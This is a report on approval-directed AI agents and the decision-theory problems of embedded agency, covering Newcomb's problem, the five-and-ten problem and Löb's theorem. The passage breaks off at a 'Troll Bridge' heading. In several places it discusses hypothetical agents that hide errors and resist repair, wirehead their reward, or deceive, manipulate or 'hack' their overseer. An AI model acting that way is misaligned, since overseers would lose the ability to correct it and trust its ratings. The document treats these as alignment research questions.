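# Embedded-agency and decision-theory problems in approval-directed agents

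## What is an approval-directed agent, and what was it meant to avoid?

An approval-directed agent is a proposed kind of AI system that estimates how highly its overseer, a particular person or system, would rate each available action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Most theoretical work on AI safety has instead considered goal-directed agents, which rank possible futures and pick whatever action they expect to lead to the best one. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), proposed approval-directed agents in a 2014 essay, Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. Arbital was a website for explanatory articles on mathematics and AI.

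In Christiano's example, an agent called Arthur has a human overseer called Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length. These ratings are hypothetical, and Hugh normally doesn't give any. Much of the appeal is that one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs without having to rate their actions. The hypothetical Hugh can also have resources the real one could never have, such as hours to think about each of a billion small decisions, powerful computers, a staff of assistants, or hindsight.

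The design limits how well the agent can perform. A goal-directed chess program should play the moves that win, whereas Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think good, so Arthur would not play a brilliant move that Hugh could not recognise even after long thought. Christiano put the limit at "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability". He hoped to raise it by having Hugh rate smaller decisions, such as which lines of play to explore, instead of the final move, and by letting Arthur help to define better overseers.

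Hugh rates actions from 0 to 1, and the scale matters because Arthur often won't know exactly what rating Hugh would give. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for staying put, so it drives. To avoid this, Christiano proposes that Hugh either reward the action that was best given what Arthur knew, or let the ratings reflect how good or bad the outcomes are. For example, Hugh could give 1 to a safe crossing, 0.995 to staying put when the bridge would have held, and 0 to a collapse. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, but staying put now has slightly more than 0.995, so Arthur stays. Arthur is maximising expected value, using Hugh's rating where a goal-directed agent would use a utility function (a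 number for how good each outcome is).

Christiano accepted the limits of an approval-directed agent mainly because of what happens when designers make a mistake. A capable goal-directed agent with slightly wrong goals has an incentive to hide the error and resist repair. If Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and would judge actions only superficially, Arthur, the approval-directed agent, works half-heartedly, and Hugh soon notices unless he would approve of actions that conceal the problem. A goal-directed agent may also make its designers' other mistakes permanent, such as a bad decision theory, bad prior beliefs or a bad attitude towards infinity. Arthur would look for flaws in its own design if Hugh would approve of the search. Nobody had built such an agent when Christiano made these arguments, and he called his details "illustrative at best".

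He added a further reason about a year later, in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*. In its example, one of two boxes holds a diamond. An overseer judging the outcome would have to find out where the diamond is, but Hugh can steer Arthur well by working out which box is more likely to hold it, given Arthur's evidence and thinking time. Evaluating an entire future, perhaps billions of years long, might take wisdom that humanity doesn't have, whereas evaluating an action takes only what the agent itself knows. That is still a great deal if the agent knows more than Hugh does.

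### Three ways to define approval

In the same essay, Christiano called the quantity that the agent maximises V(a), which is how good the human operator would consider action *a* to be, upon reflection. A programmer would need to define both "the operator" and "upon reflection". The 2014 Arbital essay gives three ways to do this, from easy to hard, and each assumes a black box that handles the difficult task of prediction.

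In the easy case, the black box can assign a probability to any English sentence. The programmer writes a question asking what Hugh would answer if he understood the situation, were asked "on a scale from 0 to 1, how good is the action a?", and had a few hours to decide. Arthur evaluates each action this way and takes the one with the highest expected answer. To use a wiser overseer, the programmer rewrites the question.

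At the other extreme, the black box is a "math intuition module" that handles only perfectly precise statements of the form "algorithm A returns output y on input x". In that case, someone has to write Hugh's approval upon reflection as an algorithm. Christiano had tried this and was "pretty hesitant" about the results, though he found it promising that any progress was possible. He expected real systems to fall between these two cases, sharing some human concepts and lacking others.

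In the last case, which Christiano thought harder still, Arthur has only examples to learn from. At each time step T, Arthur has a probabilistic model of what its sensors will report and of approval_T(*a*), the approval value of each action at that step. It takes the action with the highest expected value, advances the clock and records the next observation. Hugh may enter an approval value for any action at any time step, and Arthur updates its model. If Arthur is clever enough, it learns that "approval" refers to whatever Hugh will later type in. Christiano compared this with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximiser. AIXI would manipulate its rewards if it could, while Arthur only predicts the approval value for the present step and does not try to influence it. Even so, Christiano would not have used the method where the stakes were high.

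These definitions describe different quantities. The English question is about what Hugh would say if asked, even if nobody ever asks him. The learner's target is what Hugh will actually enter, if he enters anything, and that can depend on what Arthur does now. Arthur's estimate therefore depends on its predictions about itself, as Christiano noted. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, changes the definition further by studying an agent that maximises the score an overseer gives after the action, possibly after seeing some of its results. Oesterheld notes that Christiano seems to consider it crucial that the overseer look only at the action.

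### The problems of rational agency

Christiano's second essay was aimed at the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out that agenda. Soares and Fallenstein start from the premise that no amount of testing can establish that a machine smarter than its makers will behave well outside the test. They cite a search algorithm whose designers wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. No simulation limited to the parts thought relevant would have contained this solution.

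Soares and Fallenstein therefore thought that confidence requires theory, starting with an exact statement of the problem the machine is supposed to solve. They used chess as their example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution using game trees and backtracking. Nobody can search the full tree, but without the idea of one it is hard to explain why a practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein thought that general intelligence still lacked a comparable description of an ideal solution. They accepted that engineers might build a superintelligent system from poorly understood parts, but doubted that anyone could then align it. They did not demand that every problem be solved beforehand, since early systems might do some of the work if people had grounds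 to trust them.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) later traced these problems to a common root, which it illustrates with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, can hold the whole game in his head, and affects it only through the controller. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, made of the same stuff, and able to reason about herself and alter herself. Standard theories of rational action, including AIXI, fit Alexei, but any real machine is "embedded", meaning that it is in Emmy's position.

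Demski and Garrabrant sort Emmy's difficulties into four overlapping areas, the first of which is decision theory. Alexei can compare the results of different button presses because his game is a function from inputs to outputs. But Emmy will take exactly one action, and which one she takes is itself a fact about her world, so it is unclear what "what would happen if I did something else?" refers to.

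Embedded world-models are the second area. Textbook Bayesian reasoning starts with a set of complete hypotheses about the world and rules out those that the evidence refutes, but Emmy's head is too small to hold even one. She will also be unsure about things that follow from what she already knows. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this logical uncertainty with a box containing a complex machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A reasoner may know every part of the machine and still be unable to work out which chute the ball will fall into.

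Robust delegation concerns agents that build, or turn into, something smarter than themselves. The first agent wants a successor that will reliably serve its purposes, but cannot check in advance everything the successor will do. The successor has to learn those purposes from an agent that is inconsistent, easy to manipulate and less intelligent than itself.

The remaining area, subsystem alignment, is about an agent's own parts. A subroutine built to make money might propose plans that make money but ruin everything else, and a sufficiently broad search can produce such a subroutine without anyone intending it.

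### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have argued longest about the first of these areas, mostly through a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a reliable predictor forecast your choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected you to one-box.

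| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an action by treating it as evidence: how good is the world likely to be, given the news that you acted this way? Let the predictor be right 90% of the time, the figure that Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, uses. Then:

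- one-boxing: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000
- two-boxing: 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what an action causes. The choice cannot change what is already in the box, so the probability *p* that the million is there is the same whichever option you take. One-boxing is worth *p* × 1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth 1,000 more whatever *p* is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts auspicious acts, which are signs of a good outcome, with efficacious acts, which produce it.

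One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Wells defends CDT with a variant in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Blue-eyed people who take one box will be far richer than green-eyed people who take both, yet each blue-eyed one-boxer has given up 1,000 dollars for nothing. On this reply, one-boxers are richer because of the opportunities the predictor gave them, and their choice only cost them money. Many philosophers remain unpersuaded. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* records more than fifty years of debate with no consensus in sight.

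The puzzle is more practical for software, which is easy to copy. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Ordinary causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and so favours defection, even though two runs of the same deterministic program must make the same move. Doing better would require a theory of logical counterfactuals, an account of what else would be different if an algorithm returned an output that it does not in fact return. The theory would also have to cover harder cases, such as an opponent that makes the same move only 98% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory theory.

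### Four commitments the design does without

It seems that the designer of a goal-directed agent has to settle such matters or risk locking in a wrong answer. Christiano argued in the second Arbital essay that the designer of an approval-directed agent can leave them open, and he listed four things the design is not committed to.

The first is a decision theory, or a theory of logical counterfactuals. In Newcomb's problem, Arthur has to estimate whether Hugh, after thinking it over, would rate taking one box above taking both, so it does not have to choose between EDT and CDT. If the best current decision theory has "recognizably repugnant consequences", Hugh would predictably disapprove of acting on them. This protects only against errors that Hugh would recognize.

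The design also doesn't need values to be represented in a particular way. A utility function has to assign a number to every outcome, including infinite futures, and it can let a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweigh every other consideration. Hugh only has to say how good an action seems, in whatever terms he finds sensible.

The third item is a prior, the set of probabilities a reasoner starts from before it sees any evidence. Christiano extended the claim to priors over logical facts, the kind needed for the ball and the chutes. He conceded that whatever procedure searches for the action with the highest V may implicitly rely on a logical prior. But Arthur would not try to make future AI systems share that prior, and would defer to V about which prior they should use.

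Finally, approval direction was meant to avoid assumptions about how the agent is embedded in the world. An agent built on Alexei's pattern cannot represent damage to its own memory. According to Christiano, Arthur needs no special theory to handle such damage, because Hugh would disapprove of any action that compromised Arthur's internal integrity, and learning this "doesn't require any philosophical heavy-lifting".

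He did not claim that the underlying questions go away. The AI would still have to think about them or adopt provisional answers when they affected what it should do, and he argued separately that it could correct its mistakes as it went. His list also covers the first two of Demski and Garrabrant's areas better than the others. On delegation, he observed that no user would approve of an AI that took the user's brain apart to learn what it contains, but admitted that approval-direction "just defers the problem to the human overseer". On subsystems, he suggested that Arthur's internal decisions could be approval-directed as well. This assumes that if Hugh would approve of each step, he would also approve of the resulting behaviour.

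Christiano also raised the worry that the approach might only move the hard problems into the agent's internal organisation or the definition of V. He answered that the problems there did not look to him like the problems of rational agency, and that he would do very different research to solve them. But the agent that has to estimate V is embedded in the same world as the overseer, Hugh, who may also be thinking about the agent. This leaves open whether estimating what Hugh would approve of avoids the problems on MIRI's list or restates them.

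## What does the agent still have to predict?

To choose the action with the highest expected rating, the agent, Arthur, has to predict how its overseer, Hugh, would rate each action. Arthur doesn't need its own view of what is good. Its prediction of Hugh's rating depends on several other predictions.

Christiano doubted that predicting Hugh's opinions would be a serious problem. In the 2014 Arbital essay, he argued that an AI that couldn't would probably be well below human level at acting in the world anyway. Even a weak reasoner could learn that Hugh tends to approve of actions that get him candy and disapprove of actions that take away his control. Christiano expected simple misunderstandings to make Arthur inert instead of harmful. Hugh could guard against deeper misunderstandings by approving of the action "consult Hugh", but this helps only if Arthur predicts that approval correctly.

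Arthur also needs to know which version of Hugh to predict. Christiano worried that a Hugh who had thought for a very long time might care less about the real world, or become convinced he was living in a simulation. He preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions, which is easier to predict and leaves less time for Hugh's values to drift.

Hugh's opinion of an action depends in turn on what he thinks it would lead to. Christiano's advice to Hugh is to rate action *a* above action *b* if he expects *a* to have better consequences. If Hugh follows this advice by calculating expected values, his rating is:

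V(a) = Σ P_H(o | a) × U_H(o)

Here *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P_H(o | a) is the probability Hugh gives to outcome *o* if Arthur does *a*, and U_H(o) is how good Hugh thinks that outcome is. Arthur acts on Hugh's probabilities even when it disagrees with them. In the bridge example, if Arthur predicts that Hugh would be certain the bridge was sound, it expects a rating of 1 for driving and 0.995 for staying put, so it drives despite its own doubts.

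Christiano answers that Hugh should know whatever Arthur knows, as in his example of the diamond and the two boxes. But Hugh still has to work out what would happen if Arthur did *a*, including for actions that Arthur will never take. Demski and Garrabrant found this question hard to define for an agent that is part of its own world. Under approval direction, Hugh answers the question and Arthur predicts his answer. People answer such questions every day without a theory of them, and Christiano seems to have been relying on that.

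Many actions are also too small to judge without knowing what comes next. Opening a file may be the start of a useful repair or of a theft, so Hugh has to guess what Arthur will do later, and Arthur has to predict Hugh's guess. The same issue comes up in MONA, a recent training method that researcher David Lindner discussed on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2025). At each step, the system receives one reward for how well it did immediately and another for how much sense humans think the action makes in the long term. Lindner said the immediate reward is often zero for intermediate plans, because they haven't achieved anything yet. At those steps, guidance has to come from the human's view of the long-term effect.

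Arthur's own limits add logical uncertainty. Even if someone wrote Hugh's approval upon reflection as an exact algorithm, it might take too long to run, and Arthur would have to guess the output. Arthur also can't check all of its own reasoning. To find out whether Hugh would approve of moving data from one register to another, a computer has to move data between registers, so checking every operation would never end. Christiano accepted that at this level Arthur follows its program, as a goal-directed agent would. The program that produces Arthur's estimates may therefore contain errors that the estimates don't reveal.

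### Three readings of approval

"The rating Hugh gives to action *a*" can refer to three different quantities:

- The hypothetical rating is what Hugh would say about *a* if someone asked him about it instead of Arthur taking it.
- The forecast rating is the rating Arthur expects someone to enter for *a*, averaged over what Arthur expects itself to do.
- The earned rating is the rating Arthur expects to receive given that it takes *a*.

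The forecast and earned ratings are easier to compare as formulas. Write P(b) for the probability Arthur gives to its own doing *b*, and E[r(a) | b] for the rating it expects someone to enter for *a* if it does *b*. Then:

- forecast rating of *a* = Σ P(b) × E[r(a) | b], summed over every available action *b*
- earned rating of *a* = E[r(a) | a]

Suppose Arthur can play jazz in Hugh's office or leave it silent, and Hugh enters his ratings in the evening. If asked in the morning, Hugh would rate silence 0.7 and jazz 0.6. A day of silence wouldn't change these ratings, but a day of jazz would make him like jazz more, and he would then rate jazz 0.9 and silence 0.5.

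An agent that uses hypothetical ratings leaves the office silent, because silence has a rating of 0.7 and jazz has 0.6. One that uses earned ratings compares 0.7 for silence after a silent day with 0.9 for jazz after a day of jazz, so it plays jazz. With forecast ratings, the choice depends on what Arthur already expects to do. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that it will play jazz, silence has a forecast rating of 0.68 and jazz has 0.63. If it thinks the chance is 50%, silence has 0.60 and jazz has 0.75. The two ratings are equal at 20%, and jazz has the higher rating above that.

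It isn't obvious which choice is best for Hugh, who may be glad to have acquired the taste. But the earned rating gives Arthur credit for changing Hugh's mind, even if the change is a bad one. The hypothetical rating does so only if Hugh would approve of the change in advance.

Christiano's texts use more than one of these readings. He states the hypothetical reading most clearly in Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, which defines the rating of an action as what Hugh would say "if, instead of taking action a, we asked Hugh". This definition lets Hugh consult Arthur while he decides. The English question in the 2014 essay is also hypothetical.

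Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* bases the hypothetical on a consultation that occasionally happens. Before each decision that needs human feedback, the system flips a coin with a small chance of heads, say 0.001%, and consults a person only on heads. Either way, it acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin came up heads. Christiano argued that with a strong predictor, any failure comes either from a bad prediction or from a mistake that would also have happened with a person in charge.

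The agent that learns from examples predicts the ratings Hugh will later enter, and Christiano wrote that this prediction "depends on his self-predictions". When Arthur compares two actions, it uses the same forecast of its own behaviour for both, so neither gets special credit for how taking it would affect Hugh. Christiano later worked through a case in which one of the actions is to hack Hugh. Arthur also has to predict who will enter the ratings. According to the 2014 Arbital essay, false ratings from an outsider could influence Arthur as soon as it expects them to appear.

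A designer whose agent learns from examples need not use forecast ratings. The agent in the bootstrapping essay also learns from examples, but the programmers collect them by sometimes asking Hugh to evaluate an action that Arthur has proposed. The kind of rating depends on whether Hugh gives his opinion instead of Arthur acting or after Arthur acts. Oesterheld's agent uses earned ratings, since it maximises the score its overseer gives after the action.

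Manipulation is still possible under the hypothetical reading, because someone has to describe the action to Hugh and the description can affect his judgement. According to Arbital's later essay on abstract approval-direction, if the system learns from real ratings, its incentives to manipulate them take effect when a person sees the proposed action, not when the system carries it out. An optimiser might therefore find actions that distort Hugh's judgement merely because he looks at them. Christiano acknowledged that some safety researchers considered this a "deal-breaker".

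### Whose judgement goes inside the agent?

*Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) offers another way to see why the reading matters. It compares three kinds of agent by how each is connected to the thing that evaluates it.

A standard reinforcement learner predicts the reward it will receive and acts to maximize it. If the reward comes from a box that the agent can reach, the agent can get more reward by opening the box and changing its output. AI researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which animals stimulated the pleasure centres of their own brains through a wire.

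An "observation-utility" agent has the same box, but it feeds each possible future into the box as it is now and picks the future that scores best, rather than predicting what the box will output later. Rewiring the box to give high scores doesn't raise a future's score, because the present box does the scoring. This solves what Demski called the easy problem of wireheading.

The hard problem arises when nobody can write down the right function to put in the box. If the box has to measure how much a human likes the plan, the agent can often raise the score by manipulating the human. Demski saw approval-directed agents as a way around this. They maximise a human's approval of each action instead of planning to increase approval overall. The human's judgement takes the place of the observation-utility agent's current utility function.

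Demski thought this raised two new questions: how anyone could trust the agent's learned model of human evaluation, and how such an agent could compete with systems that plan ahead.

His bridge-building example shows why trust is difficult. Suppose people train an AI to recognise bridge-building by labelling examples. An AI that judges only its camera images may learn to play itself a video of a bridge going up. The designers can prevent this by having it judge its model of what is physically happening instead. But the hypothesis that "building a bridge" means "whatever the people labelled as building a bridge" will always fit the training examples at least as well as the intended meaning. Further examples can't rule it out, because people would label those too.

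A learned model of approval seems open to the same mistake. The programmers may want Arthur to learn what Hugh would think of an action, but "whatever someone enters as Hugh's rating" fits the data at least as well. Christiano expected a clever enough learner to reach that conclusion. A design meant to use hypothetical ratings could then end up using forecast or earned ones. For the bridge, Demski tentatively suggested having people give feedback on the AI's hypotheses, for example by classifying bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. The AI would then have to explain its learned models in terms people could understand, which he regarded as a separate large problem.

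### Byrnes's two difficulties

In March 2026, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain algorithms, returned to Demski's comparison in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. He doubts that Christiano's proposed training methods, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), would work very well, but thinks approval direction may have merit. Byrnes (2026) contrasts two designs. The first agent maximises the evaluation that a human will eventually give, so it has reason to deceive or manipulate that human. The second has the human evaluate its plans before it acts. A plan to brainwash the human then generally scores badly, because the human judging it hasn't been brainwashed.

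In this report's terms, the agent that seeks the eventual evaluation uses earned ratings, while Byrnes's approval-directed agent uses hypothetical ratings. Byrnes applies hypothetical ratings to whole plans, whereas Demski described approval of individual actions, so Byrnes's agent also has to predict where a plan leads. The present human can reject a plan to brainwash him only if the agent has predicted that the plan would brainwash him and represents it that way.

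Byrnes gives two reasons why a real person can't inspect the machine's plans directly. The plans may be represented in terms people can't read, and there would be billions or trillions of evaluations to make, since even one person going about his day considers several plans a second. The agent therefore needs a learned stand-in for the human, which may come to differ from the person it replaces.

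The other difficulty would remain even if the stand-in were a perfect copy. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and must decide whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The human has no idea what this means, so a faithful model of the human can't provide useful guidance. An agent that seeks earned ratings is less restricted, because it can try the idea and show the human the results.

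Christiano had recognised this limit much earlier. Arbital's *Act based agents* says that approval direction and two related designs share the drawback that "they only have as much foresight as the user". He thought this limit also helped make them robust. He hoped that users could keep up with help from other AI systems and people they trusted, and thought it would be fine if a person took days to evaluate a decision that the machine had made in seconds. Byrnes rejects the training scheme that Christiano developed to make this work, so for him the problem remains unsolved.

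Byrnes gives a similar example in people. Alex takes pride in being honest because he admires someone, also called Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking him honest, and Hugh would be impressed. But Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan now, which gives Alex a reason not to carry it out. Byrnes concedes that other motives may win. He also notes that what matters is what Alex believes Hugh values, whether or not he is right, so the human case also has the problem that the stand-in can differ from the original. The example suggests that a mind can work this way but doesn't show how to make one do so reliably. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the analogy leads to a solution to the two difficulties.

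The table sets out what Arthur has to predict under each reading when it considers action *a*.

| Reading | Prediction about Hugh | Prediction about Arthur's present choice | How the action's effect on Hugh counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical rating | What he would say if someone asked him instead of Arthur doing *a* | None required by the definition | Only as Hugh would judge it in advance |
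| Forecast rating | What he, or someone else, will enter for *a* | A probability for every available action | Weighted by the chance that Arthur does *a* |
| Earned rating | What he will enter if Arthur does *a* | None, since Arthur supposes each action in turn | In full |

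## Can self-knowledge lead the agent to choose the worse action?

To compare earned ratings, Arthur supposes that it takes each action in turn and works out what rating would follow. This is routine for an agent that doesn't know what it will do. But Arthur is a program, and if it can read its own code, it may be able to prove which action it will take. It then has to suppose that it does something it provably won't do, and this can make the better action look worse.

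### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with a very easy choice. An agent can take a 5-dollar note or a 10-dollar note, and it cares only about money. Both the agent and its world are short programs that can refer to each other's code. The world program returns 5 if the agent outputs 5, and 10 if the agent outputs 10. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of this form:

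"If the agent outputs 5, the world returns x, and if the agent outputs 10, the world returns y."

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the agent finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the 5, even though the 10 is worth more.

This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that if a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. In symbols, with □ meaning "it is provable that":

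□(□P → P) → □P

The argument also depends on what "if" means in formal logic. "If X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false.

Let P be the sentence "if the agent outputs 5, the world returns 5, and if the agent outputs 10, the world returns 0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds it. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent outputs 5.
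3. The world then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not output 10, so the second half has a false "if" part and is true as well.
5. Therefore, if there is a proof of P, P is true.
6. The agent's own logic can carry out steps 1 to 5, because they use only the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can prove P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, and P is true. The agent's mistake is to treat "if the agent outputs 10, the world returns 0" as information about what the 10 is worth, when the sentence is true only because the agent doesn't take the 10. Further thought doesn't correct the mistake, and neither does experience, because the agent never takes the 10 and so never sees what it would get.

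Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly. Their agent takes the 10 by default, so only a proof that favours the 5 can change its choice. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what both actions pay, starting with the shortest, and act on the first it found. In this simple world, that agent takes the 10. But a programmer could make the world program much harder to predict without changing what it returns. A proof that works through the program would then be much longer, while the spurious proof would hardly grow, so the agent would find the spurious one first.

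People don't seem to have this trouble. Someone who knows she will take the 10 might think that she would have to be blind to take the 5. That odd prediction does no harm because it concerns the worse option, whereas the formal agent's odd prediction concerns the better one. Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that it remains unclear how an agent should reason about acting differently, even when it knows everything else about its world. They aren't mainly worried that future machines will be misled by their own predictions.

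### The same choice with ratings

Suppose Hugh, the overseer, would rate taking the 5 at 0.5 and taking the 10 at 1.0. If Arthur uses earned ratings, it searches for proofs of "if I take the 5, I receive x, and if I take the 10, I receive y". As before, it takes the 5 if it finds a proof in which x is larger than y.

Let P now be "if I take the 5, I receive 0.5, and if I take the 10, I receive 0". If P has a proof, Arthur takes the 5 and receives 0.5. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half of P is true too. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof, and Arthur takes the action that Hugh likes less. This assumes that Arthur can prove what Hugh will do, which is unrealistic if Hugh is a person but not if Hugh is a program.

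Hugh's disapproval can't protect Arthur here, although Christiano expected it to prevent the bad consequences of a mistaken decision theory, because Arthur is wrong about how Hugh would rate taking the 10. Arthur expects a rating of 0.5 for taking the 5 and gets 0.5, so nothing contradicts its belief about the 10.

With hypothetical ratings, Arthur can treat V as a program that takes an action and returns Hugh's rating. V(five) is 0.5 and V(ten) is 1.0. Arthur looks for proofs of "V(five) = x and V(ten) = y", and again takes the 5 only if x is larger than y.

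To repeat the argument, let Q be "V(five) = 0.5 and V(ten) = 0". If Q had a proof, Arthur would take the 5, but that wouldn't make Q true. The claim that V(ten) is 0 has no "if" part that Arthur's choice could make false. V(ten) is what a program returns on a particular input, and the program returns 1.0 whatever Arthur does. Step 4 therefore fails, and Löb's theorem no longer applies. Unless Arthur's logic is inconsistent, it has no proof of Q. Arthur could even prove in advance that it will take the 10 without affecting its estimate of V(five).

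This supports the later Arbital essay's claim that the design needs no particular theory of logical counterfactuals. Arthur doesn't have to ask what would be true if its own program returned something else. An agent that seeks earned ratings could avoid the error similarly if it had a function that gave Hugh's eventual rating for each action, but finding that function from inside the world is the hard part. Demski and Garrabrant observe that whoever sets a decision problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, which they think is most of the work. The definition of V makes this division for Arthur.

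The English question in the 2014 Arbital essay has an "if" part, which is normally false because nobody asks Hugh for his rating. In formal logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. If Arthur reads the question this way and can prove that nobody will ask, it can prove, without Löb's theorem, both that Hugh would answer 0 if asked and that he would answer 1 if asked. Consulting Hugh occasionally at random, as Christiano suggests, is one remedy because it sometimes makes the "if" part true.

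### When the overseer knows the agent's code

Even when V is a function, its values depend on how Hugh works out what would happen if Arthur took the 10. A person looking at two banknotes can do this easily. But Christiano suggested in the 2014 Arbital essay that Arthur could oversee a more powerful successor. In that role, Arthur might have the successor's code and reason about it formally.

Suppose the overseer is a program that searches for proofs about dollars, as the agent did in the original problem. If it finds a proof that the 5 leads to more money, it rates the 5 above the 10. Otherwise, it gives the usual ratings of 0.5 and 1.0. Arthur works out both ratings and takes the action with the higher rating.

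Let P again be the sentence "If Arthur takes the 5, it gets 5, and if Arthur takes the 10, it gets 0." If P has a proof, the overseer finds it and rates the 5 higher, so Arthur takes the 5. That makes both halves of P true, as before. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof, and Arthur does take the 5. This time the overseer made the error, by relying on a misleading conditional. Arthur made none, since its values for V(five) and V(ten) are both correct.

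A human Hugh could make a similar mistake without proving anything. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path. It could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and then it would be insane, with many other bad consequences. If the agent always goes left for that reason, its reasoning has gone wrong. Hugh might reason the same way about an action that a working Arthur would never take. He might conclude that only a broken Arthur would take it, and that a broken Arthur would go on to do damage. He would then rate the action low, and that rating would be why a working Arthur never takes it.

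Hugh could instead ask what would happen if a working Arthur took the action. But if Arthur's code determines that Arthur won't take it, Hugh has to evaluate the logical counterfactual that Arthur avoided. Common sense is probably enough for this when the choice is between two banknotes.

### Actions with probability zero

The problem doesn't go away if Arthur uses probabilities instead of proofs. An earned rating is then a conditional expectation, which Arthur calculates from conditional probabilities:

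P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Let A be "Arthur takes the 10" and B be "Arthur receives 1.0". The probability of B given A is P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A). If Arthur is certain that it won't take the 10, both probabilities on the right are zero, so P(B | A) is 0/0, which is undefined. What Arthur does next depends on how its program handles an undefined value.

Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes two stable outcomes for an agent choosing between 5 and 10. The agent may always take the 10 and expect bad things to follow from taking the 5, or always take the 5 and expect bad things to follow from taking the 10. In both cases its beliefs about its own behaviour are accurate. In *EDT vs CDT 2*, Christiano (2018) acknowledged that the problem of conditioning on the impossible is an important argument for CDT, and that he had left it out of an earlier defence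 of EDT.

Forecast ratings don't have this gap if Hugh rates the 10 whether or not Arthur takes it, because an action with probability zero drops out of the average.

Taylor noticed that the bad outcome is very unstable. If Arthur gives taking the 10 any positive probability p, even one in a billion, the probability that the 10 earns 1.0, conditional on his taking it, is p/p, or 1. She therefore designed a version of EDT that treats certainty as a limit. It starts with beliefs that give every possibility a positive probability, lets some of those probabilities shrink towards zero, and uses the limits of the conditional probabilities. She proved that this agent always takes the 10.

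Taylor's proof relies on an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The proof shows that a consistent solution exists but doesn't give a runnable program. For choices among more than two actions, she splits the decision into a chain of yes-or-no choices made by separate agents. An agent early in the chain might expect a later one to choose badly, and so never pass control to it. Taylor first thought her construction prevented this, but later noted that it sometimes doesn't.

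Even a defined answer may be bad. According to Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that is only 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem can often still find the spurious proof within that 95%. If an agent can imagine taking the other action only through a hardware failure, its estimate of that action may reflect the effects of broken hardware more than those of the action.

### Keeping the agent unsure of its choice

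Another repair is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't take an action immediately takes it. In the five-and-ten problem, P implies that taking the 10 would return 0, while the world's code implies that it would return 10. Both can be true only if the agent doesn't take the 10. So an agent that proves P can also prove that it won't take the 10. The rule then makes it take the 10, so the original argument fails at step 2.

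A learning agent can get a similar effect by exploring, which means taking each action at random with some small probability. If it faces similar choices often enough, it finds out what each action leads to. This works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it may treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

Even unpredictable exploration can mislead an agent about what would happen if it chose an action deliberately. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. The interviewer might not punish a rare, random theft, either because they can't predict it or because they see no point in punishing a one-off. But an agent that stole deliberately would look untrustworthy and might not get the job.

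Exploration has an additional drawback under approval direction, because Arthur doesn't choose its random actions for their ratings. If it makes a million small decisions a day and explores on one in a thousand, it takes about 1,000 random actions a day, some of which Hugh may strongly oppose. Hugh could exclude dangerous actions from exploration, but Arthur would then have no experience of them, and if it was certain it would never take them, their conditional ratings would be undefined again.

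### Troll Bridge

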